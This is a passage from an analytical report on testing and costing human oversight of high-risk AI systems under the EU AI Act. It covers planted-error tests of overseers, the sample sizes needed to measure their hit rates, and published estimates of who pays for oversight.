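AESIA's guide recommends planted errors to counter automation bias. The provider builds a "forced error" mode that produces them and describes it in the manuals. The deployer uses this mode to test the system before release and to train the people who will work with it, then analyses their responses to judge how well they can monitor the system.

The guide gives two examples. In the first, insulin pump software proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice the problem, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. In the second, welfare software proposes a payment that doesn't match a family's income and needs, and the official has to correct it. Both examples require the overseer to correct the error as well as object to it, which is sensible because the patient is still in danger if the doctor replaces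 one dangerous dose with another.

AESIA's description of the mode does not specify a number of errors or a pass mark, and each of its two examples involves a single wrong output. A provider that followed the examples literally could leave out silent failures, like the unreported faults in the Berlin experiment. Providers could easily extend the mode to cover such failures, for example by having the insulin software stop updating a patient's blood values without warning.

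### Objections to planted errors

Overseers may learn to recognise planted errors by how they look. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 images with projected threats and judged that 34% contained visible artefacts or unrealistic scenes, such as a gun that seemed to pass through another object or lay on top of a small purse. This affected 65% of images where the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% where it had placed the threat in a bag. A screener who searches for artefacts could score well on planted threats and still miss a real bomb. Using whole past scans avoids most of these artefacts, but an old date or an unfamiliar software version could still show that a scan was planted, so the hospital has to match those details to current cases.

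Even a realistic library contains only errors that someone has already found. If nobody has noticed that the tool misses thin bleeds along the skull, the hospital can't plant examples of this fault. A high score therefore shows only that overseers can catch known kinds of error. The hospital should add newly confirmed errors to the library, particularly those that overseers missed, and remove errors that the tool no longer makes.

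Planting errors also makes errors more common. If the hospital adds 20 wrong readings to a month of 1,000 scans that already contains 50, the share of wrong readings rises from 5% to about 7%. If the tool makes only ten errors a month, the share nearly triples, from 1% to about 3%, and two out of three errors the radiologist sees are artificial. This can help with training because people find more targets when targets are less rare. But people may also raise more false alarms, as participants did when Wolfe and other researchers showed them bursts of common targets.

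Planting errors to test overseers makes errors more frequent, which affects the measurement most if the planting is temporary. A radiologist who catches 70% of errors during a month of planting may catch fewer once it stops and errors become rarer. If the hospital keeps planting errors at the same rate, her score measures how well she detects them under her normal working conditions.

The most serious objection is that a planted error could harm someone. AESIA says the mode should work only in test environments, because planted errors in live use could cause real ones. That rule is right for the insulin pump, where a doctor might approve a false dose before the software reveals it. But people in a test environment know they are being tested, and they probably check more carefully than they would at the end of a night shift. A hospital could reduce this difference by adding past cases to a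 radiologist's ordinary shift, through software not connected to current patients' records. The radiologist should know that some cases are planted, as the airport screeners did, but not which ones.

### Comparing two interfaces

Planted errors also allow a provider to test whether a new interface helps overseers. People who match the intended overseers work through the same kinds of cases with the old and new designs, and each half of the group starts with a different one, so that practice doesn't favour either. The provider should measure four things:

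- **Hit rate:** with separate figures for each type of planted error, such as false marks and missed bleeds.
- **False-alarm rate:** to check that a higher hit rate doesn't just mean that people object more often.
- **Time to detection:** the time from when the error appears to when the overseer objects. An average over caught errors is misleading, since it leaves out those that nobody caught. It is better to report the share caught while there was still time to act.
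- **Correct intervention:** the share of errors for which she also did the right thing, such as correcting the reading or sending the scan to the on-call radiologist.

Each group of overseers needs to be tested separately, because a display that helps neuroradiologists may not help emergency doctors. Senior engineers from the provider are a poor substitute for either group, because they already know how the tool fails. The right intervention for an emergency doctor may be a referral, so the test shouldn't penalise her for failing to locate the bleed herself.

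A clinical safety officer needs a different test because she looks for changes over time. The provider could show her charts of simulated monthly data, some with a planted rise in errors on one scanner, and count how many simulated months pass before she reports the rise. The provider could measure her false-alarm rate using charts without a rise.

### How many known errors a test needs

The number of known errors needed to estimate a hit rate is approximately:

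n = z² × H × (1 − H) / E²

H is the expected hit rate, E is the acceptable margin of error and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For a hit rate of 60% and a margin of ten percentage points, n = 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1², or 92.2, so the test needs 93 known errors for each group of overseers. If a group caught 56 of the 93, the provider could report a hit rate of about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 70%.

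Other questions need more cases:

| What the provider wants to know | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| A hit rate of about 60%, to within 10 points | 93 errors per group |
| The same hit rate, to within 5 points | 369 errors per group |
| A false-alarm rate of about 10%, to within 5 points | 139 correct outputs per group |
| Whether a new design raises the hit rate from 60% to 70%, with an 80% chance of detecting the rise | About 350 errors per design and group |

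The last row assumes that different people test each design. If the same people test both designs, the provider may need fewer errors. But 93 errors per design are too few for most comparisons, because the margin of error on the difference would be about 14 percentage points.

These figures also assume that responses are independent, but one careful radiologist may catch nearly every error while a tired one misses most of them. The usual correction is to multiply n, the number of errors needed, by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of errors each person sees and ρ measures how similar one person's responses are. If each overseer sees ten errors and ρ is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9 and the test needs about 177 errors, or 18 overseers instead of ten. Testing more people is therefore better than giving more cases to a few.

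A test with a realistic share of errors has to be much longer. If 5% of outputs are wrong, as with the head-scan tool, overseers have to review 1,860 readings to see 93 errors. A test with 93 errors and 139 correct readings has only 232 cases, but 40% of them are wrong, so the hit rate will probably be higher than in normal use. The short test is more suitable for comparing two designs, since the same distortion affects both. A provider that wants to claim a particular hit rate in practice needs the longer test.

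### Checklists or experiments

Regulators have to decide how much of this testing to require. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two extremes. At one, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm, for example, that the overseer has been trained, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. At the other, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect errors, intervene when necessary and override bad outputs correctly.

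A checklist is cheap and easy to apply to many products, but an auditor who uses one can certify oversight that doesn't work. In the Berlin experiment with unreported faults, every student had heard that the aid could fail and had received training, so both groups would have passed those two items on the checklist. Yet 80% of one group missed the first unreported fault. Adding items doesn't solve the problem, because an auditor could go on specifying skills, working hours and training topics forever.

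Experiments measure whether overseers detect malfunctions, which is what the law is meant to achieve. But they require expertise in psychology or human–computer interaction, and results from one setting may not apply in another. Langer and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how often to repeat them, for example after a software update or a change of staff. Some malfunctions, such as an unfair shortlist, are hard to plant in an experiment because people disagree about the right answer.

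The paper, a position paper without new data, suggests combining the two, for instance by requiring an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. This proposal seems too lenient, because the students' training would have given a clear but wrong result on the checklist, and so no experiment would have been required. The paper argues more convincingly that without concrete standards, a company can afterwards justify almost any form of oversight as the best possible.

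A regulator could reasonably ask for a checklist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stop button works and whether training covered each main kind of failure. For detection, it could ask the provider to run at least one experiment with each intended group of overseers before selling the system. The provider would state beforehand which errors it will plant, the lowest acceptable hit rate and the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. It would then report the results in the instructions for use, along with the share of test cases that contained errors. These requirements would fit naturally in the draft European standard's short clause on testing for automation bias.

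Hospitals could run a much smaller check with their own staff and scans. If radiologists caught 12 of 20 planted errors, their true hit rate could be from about 39% to 78%, too wide a range to confirm a provider's claim of 60%. But if they caught only four, the hospital would have good reason to investigate. It could repeat the check after an update that changes the tool's typical errors, when a new group of overseers starts, or after overseers miss several real errors.

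## What do these features cost, and who pays?

In the realistic test of the head-scan tool described in the previous section, each group of overseers checks 1,860 readings. At two minutes each and €80 an hour, their time costs €4,960 per group. The provider pays this once for each version it tests, while the hospital pays for its radiologists' checking time every month it uses the tool.

### One-off and running costs

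| Cost | When it arises | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|
| Interface design | Once, then at each redesign | Provider |
| Alerts, logs and drift monitoring | Once, plus maintenance | Provider |
| Connection to local computer systems | Once, then when those systems change | Deployer |
| Experiments with overseers | Once, then after major updates | Provider; deployer for local checks |
| Instructions and documentation | Once, then at each update | Provider |
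| Training | At the start, then at intervals | Provider for the material, deployer for staff hours |
| Overseers' checking time | Every day | Deployer |
| False alarms and wrong objections | Every day | Deployer |
| Slower decisions | Every day | Deployer, and the people who wait |

Providers will try to recover their share of the costs through their prices, so deployers may end up paying much of the costs in the first half of the table too.

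The provider chooses the design, but the hospital bears most of the daily cost of using it. Suppose a better layout saved a radiologist 30 seconds when checking each of 1,000 scans a month. At €80 an hour, that would be worth €8,000 a year to one hospital and €800,000 a year to a hundred. If the layout cost €200,000 to develop, the hospitals' combined savings would soon exceed that, but the provider would gain only if hospitals paid more for it or chose it over a competitor's. Hospitals can do that only if they know how long a check takes, so they should ask for measured checking times before signing a contract. Without those measurements, a provider has a financial reason to leave more of the checking work to the hospital.

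### What the Commission expected in 2021

The best-known cost estimates are forecasts made before the law was final. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated the cost of the requirements the Commission outlined in a 2020 policy paper. Using the Standard Cost Model, they divided each legal duty into activities, estimated the hours each would take, multiplied those hours by a wage, and added the cost of purchases and extra staff. They assumed a wage of €32 an hour, the EU average for the information and communication sector. Experts they consulted thought this was too low.

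The estimates concern a hypothetical AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. For human oversight, they consist of three items:

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 27 hours of administration for hiring, software and training | €864 |
| Additional software | €500 |
| A tenth of a data scientist's time for a year | €6,400 |
| **Total** | **€7,764** |

This is about 4.6% of the system's assumed value. All five sets of requirements together came to €29,277, or 17%. Renda and colleagues expected the additional cost to fall to about 11% by 2025, because firms would already do some of the work for other reasons.

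Most of the estimated cost of oversight is for staff time. At €32 an hour, €6,400 buys 200 hours a year, or only one minute for each of the head-scan tool's 12,000 annual scans. That time would come from a data scientist, who probably can't tell whether a bright spot is blood. The estimate includes €500 for software but nothing for redesigning an interface or testing it with overseers. Renda and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know how many systems lacked adequate oversight, what kind of oversight would count as meaningful, or whether systems would need a redesign. They also didn't separate developers' costs from deployers'.

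In its impact assessment, the European Commission separated the cost of human oversight from the costs to providers. It treated oversight as a running cost for the organisation that uses the system and estimated it at €5,000 to €8,000 a year per application. It expected providers to spend €6,000 to €7,000 per application on the requirements for data, documentation and information. Its forecast of total costs across the EU, €100 million to €500 million by 2025, left out human oversight because that cost fell on users.

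The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021), which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, gave the first draft a negative opinion, partly because it didn't show clearly how large the costs were. The Board approved a revised draft but found that it still didn't justify its cost estimates or give their sources. It asked the Commission to explain where and why its figures differed from those in the supporting study.

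In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson make the related criticism that the Commission relied on the study but sometimes interpreted its figures differently, for example by excluding whole categories of cost. They therefore insist on treating the two documents as separate sources. Quoting €500 million as the cost of the high-risk rules, for instance, omits the cost of human overseers.

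In its proposal to amend the Act, the European Commission (2025) warned that missing standards and delays in appointing authorities risked "significantly increasing the compliance costs" for businesses and public authorities. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief drawing on 15 interviews, calls human oversight a recurring concern and recommends updating the rules on it. There still seem to be no good published figures for what deployers spend on oversight.

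### The monthly cost of checking head scans

A hospital can make its own estimate from the number of outputs its staff check and how long each check takes. The table compares having a radiologist check all 1,000 of the head-scan tool's monthly readings with having her check only the 135 that the looser alert setting flags, which include 40 of the errors.

The figures are invented. In this example, her time costs €80 an hour, and she recognises three quarters of the flagged errors but wrongly rejects a fifth of the flagged correct readings. Each wrong objection takes ten minutes to resolve for a colleague whose time costs the same.

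| | Check every reading | Check only flagged readings |
|---|---|---|
| Time per reading | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Cost of her time | €2,667 | €900 |
| Errors caught | 30 | 30 |
| Cost of her time per error caught | €89 | €30 |
| Errors she sees but doesn't recognise | 20 | 10 |
| Errors she never sees | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong objections | 95 | 19 |
| Cost of wrong objections | €1,267 | €253 |
| Total cost | €3,933 | €1,153 |
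| Total cost per error caught | €131 | €38 |

The alert lets her catch as many errors for less than a third of the cost. But the averages leave out the cost of looking for the ten errors she never sees. If she also spent two minutes on each of the 865 unflagged readings, she would catch six more errors at her usual hit and false-alarm rates. Including the cost of her wrong objections, each would cost about €574. The hospital might be willing to pay that to find a missed bleed, but not to correct a harmless calcification.

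Checking every reading costs €32,000 a year in her time, four times the top of the Commission's range. Checking only flagged readings costs €10,800, still above the range. A system with fewer outputs could easily fall within it, but because the cost grows with every output, a fixed sum per application describes it poorly.

### When a check is worth its cost

The same calculation works for other systems. The break-even value, V, is the amount of harm that catching an average error has to prevent for oversight to pay for itself:

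V = (R × t × w + N × (1 − p) × F × C + M) / (N × p × H)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Outputs per month |
| R | Outputs the overseer checks |
| t | Hours per check |
| w | Cost of an hour of her time |
| p | Error prevalence |
| H | Share of all errors she catches |
| F | Share of all correct outputs she wrongly rejects |
| C | Cost of each wrong objection |
| M | Monthly cost of software, training and other fixed items |

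If M is zero, V is €131 when the radiologist checks every reading and €38 when she checks only the flagged ones. The alert software saves money if it costs less than about €2,780 a month.

V also rises as a tool improves. If only 1% of readings are wrong and the radiologist still catches 60% of the errors, checking everything costs about €664 per error caught. She would probably catch a smaller share as errors became rarer, which would raise the cost further. A provider that makes its tool more accurate therefore gives hospitals a financial reason to check it less.

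The formula depends on putting a price on harm, which is sometimes impossible. In a table reproduced by the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission listed the benefit of fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights as "not quantifiable". A hospital can estimate what a missed bleed costs in longer stays and extra treatment, though not what it means to the patient. An employer has no comparable figure for the harm done when its software rejects an applicant because of her accent. The formula is therefore better for choosing between methods of oversight than for deciding whether to have oversight at all.

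A wrong objection can also do more harm than taking up the ten minutes assumed here. If it delays surgery, C has to include the consequences for the patient. Checking every scan could then be more dangerous as well as more expensive, because it produces five times as many wrong objections.

### What explanations and forced reflection cost in time

A small delay adds up when it applies to every output. These figures convert extra seconds into money for the hospital's 1,000 monthly scans:

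| Feature | Extra time per scan | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short explanation beside every reading | 5 seconds | €111 |
| Tool's answer withheld for a while | 30 seconds | €667 |
| The same delay, but only for the 50 least confident readings | 30 seconds | €33 |
| Full unaided reading before the answer appears | 2 minutes | €2,667 |

The 50 readings in the third row contained almost a third of the errors in the earlier calibration example. By delaying only these, the hospital could apply the delay to that share of the errors for a twentieth of the cost.

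The actual cost can be lower than such sums suggest. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with the help of an AI tool. Some had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings. This did not lengthen the task, perhaps because they would have done the same thinking anyway, in a different order. However, it also made them less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right, so the step seems to have made them more willing to object rather than better at recognising errors. A hospital might therefore avoid paying for extra reading time but still have to pay for dealing with wrong objections.

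Some features save time. In the needle-guidance experiment, experts with an extra window finished about 12% faster. An explanation that shortened each check from 30 seconds to five would save the hospital about €556 a month. Monitoring can also save time. When the Mayo Clinic's artery program was unavailable, the median time to prepare a case rose by 25 minutes. At €80 an hour, that would cost about €33 per case. If monitoring prevented 100 such delays, it would save about €3,300.

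### Do interpretable models cost accuracy?

A provider could also make errors easier to see by using an interpretable model, one simple enough for people to follow its reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether such models make more errors than complex ones.

A well-known project on pneumonia from the 1990s suggests that a model people can read may be less accurate. A neural network ranked patients by their risk of death better than logistic regression, a simpler formula, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77. The researchers still preferred the simpler formula for patients, because another readable model, trained on the same data, had learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. Hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. A doctor who trusted the model could have sent those patients home. The neural network had probably learned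 the same pattern, but nobody could see it.

Caruana and colleagues returned to this problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Their model added up a separate score for each factor, such as age or asthma, and for some pairs of factors. It was about as accurate as the best opaque methods, and doctors could see the score for asthma and correct it. Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that there is often no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, especially where the data consist of meaningful variables. She accepts that interpretable models can take more expertise and computing time to build, which would be a one-off cost for the provider.

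Rudin's argument is stronger for credit scoring than for head scans. Income and past defaults are meaningful on their own, unlike a single pixel, and opaque image models get much of their strength from combining millions of pixels in ways nobody specified. Researchers have also built more interpretable image models, but a provider would have to show that one of them matches the best opaque model on head scans before concluding that interpretability doesn't reduce accuracy.

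Some loss of accuracy can be worthwhile if overseers catch more errors as a result. Suppose an interpretable tool makes 60 errors a month instead of 50. If the radiologist catches 60% of errors with either tool, she misses 24 instead of 20, and patients are worse off. They are better off if she catches more than two thirds of the interpretable tool's errors. A provider would have to test whether overseers do catch more errors with the interpretable tool, because people who could see the apartment-price formula corrected its large mistake less than others did.

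### Small firms and several kinds of overseer

The loudest dispute has been over the cost to small firms, though it has little to do with human oversight. A 2021 report by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated that a small or medium-sized firm that deployed a high-risk system could face costs of up to €400,000 (Mueller, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*). Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, calculated that this would cut an average firm's profits by 40%, assuming a turnover of €10 million and a 10% profit margin.

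Most of the €400,000 pays for a quality management system, the internal procedures a company uses to control how it develops products. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff left this cost out because they assumed that most companies that make AI systems already have such procedures, and they called including it "misleading". CEPS (2021), the research institute that led the Commission's study, replied that the think tank had used an upper limit that covered all AI systems. The study assumed that only 10% of them would be high-risk. CEPS nevertheless put the cost of a new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year. The Commission's assumption is therefore reasonable for an established maker of medical devices but not for a start-up without such a system.

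The €31 billion figure remained in use after the argument over how the think tank calculated it. Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, used a figure of the same size when she called for lighter rules for makers of machines and medical devices. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* makes a more useful criticism of the EU study, which is that a total for compliance costs doesn't show whether small firms suffer disproportionately or how much of the cost firms pass on to consumers.

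Small firms are at a disadvantage in oversight mainly because design and testing cost roughly the same however many customers a provider has. A realistic test takes €4,960 of participants' time, which is about €50 per hospital for a provider with 100 customers but €2,480 for one with two. Small deployers have a similar problem, because a data scientist who costs €6,400 a year adds €0.53 to the cost of each scan at a hospital that does 12,000 scans a year, and €5.33 at one that does 1,200.

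Langer and colleagues point out that providers and deployers also face uncertainty, because without standards to test against, they won't know whether they comply. They add that this may be hardest on small businesses that can't afford a compliance department. Some might not use AI at all. A finished standard could help them more than a discount on fees, because each firm would no longer have to pay for its own interpretation of "appropriate and proportionate".

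Supporting overseers with different expertise adds design work, and each group needs its own test. Suppose an additional screen for emergency doctors costs €60,000 to design, test and maintain over five years. One hospital would pay €1,000 a month for it. If 100 hospitals shared the cost, each would pay €10 a month, which is less than the cost of eight minutes of a doctor's time. A provider with many customers has little excuse for offering only an expert display. A small provider could limit the cost by building a layered interface with the same top layer for all users, or by restricting the tool to users with one level of expertise and stating this in the tool's instructions.

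### When oversight costs more than the automation saves

Suppose a radiologist takes five minutes to read a scan without the tool, and the hospital bought the tool so that she could check its reading in two. Reading 1,000 scans a month unaided would cost €6,667. Checking the tool's readings and resolving wrong objections would cost €3,933, leaving €2,733 for the licence, training and monitoring. If a check that catches 60% of the errors takes four minutes instead, the cost rises to €6,600 and only €67 is left, so almost any licence fee would make using the tool more expensive than reading unaided.

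The hospital could restore its savings by allowing the radiologist only one minute per scan. If she then caught 20% of the errors instead of 60%, she would miss 40 a month instead of 20. The savings would appear in the next budget, but many of the extra errors might never be discovered. Ben Green warns about this kind of nominal oversight.

Employers may also find that they have dismissed the people they need. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, argues that some companies now hire back former senior staff as contractors, often at higher rates, to supervise the software that replaced them. Her opinion article doesn't measure how common this is, but the problem is plausible because good overseers often need the same domain expertise that the employer hoped to save on.

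A tool that saves no money can still be worth having, for example if it finds bleeds that radiologists miss or moves urgent scans to the top of the list. The hospital should count those benefits explicitly and decide how much it will pay for them. If the tool's only benefit is speed and a proper check uses up the time it saves, the hospital could limit the tool to cases that are quick to check, or stop using it. The hospital can't give the overseer less time than she needs, because Article 26 requires it to provide the necessary support.
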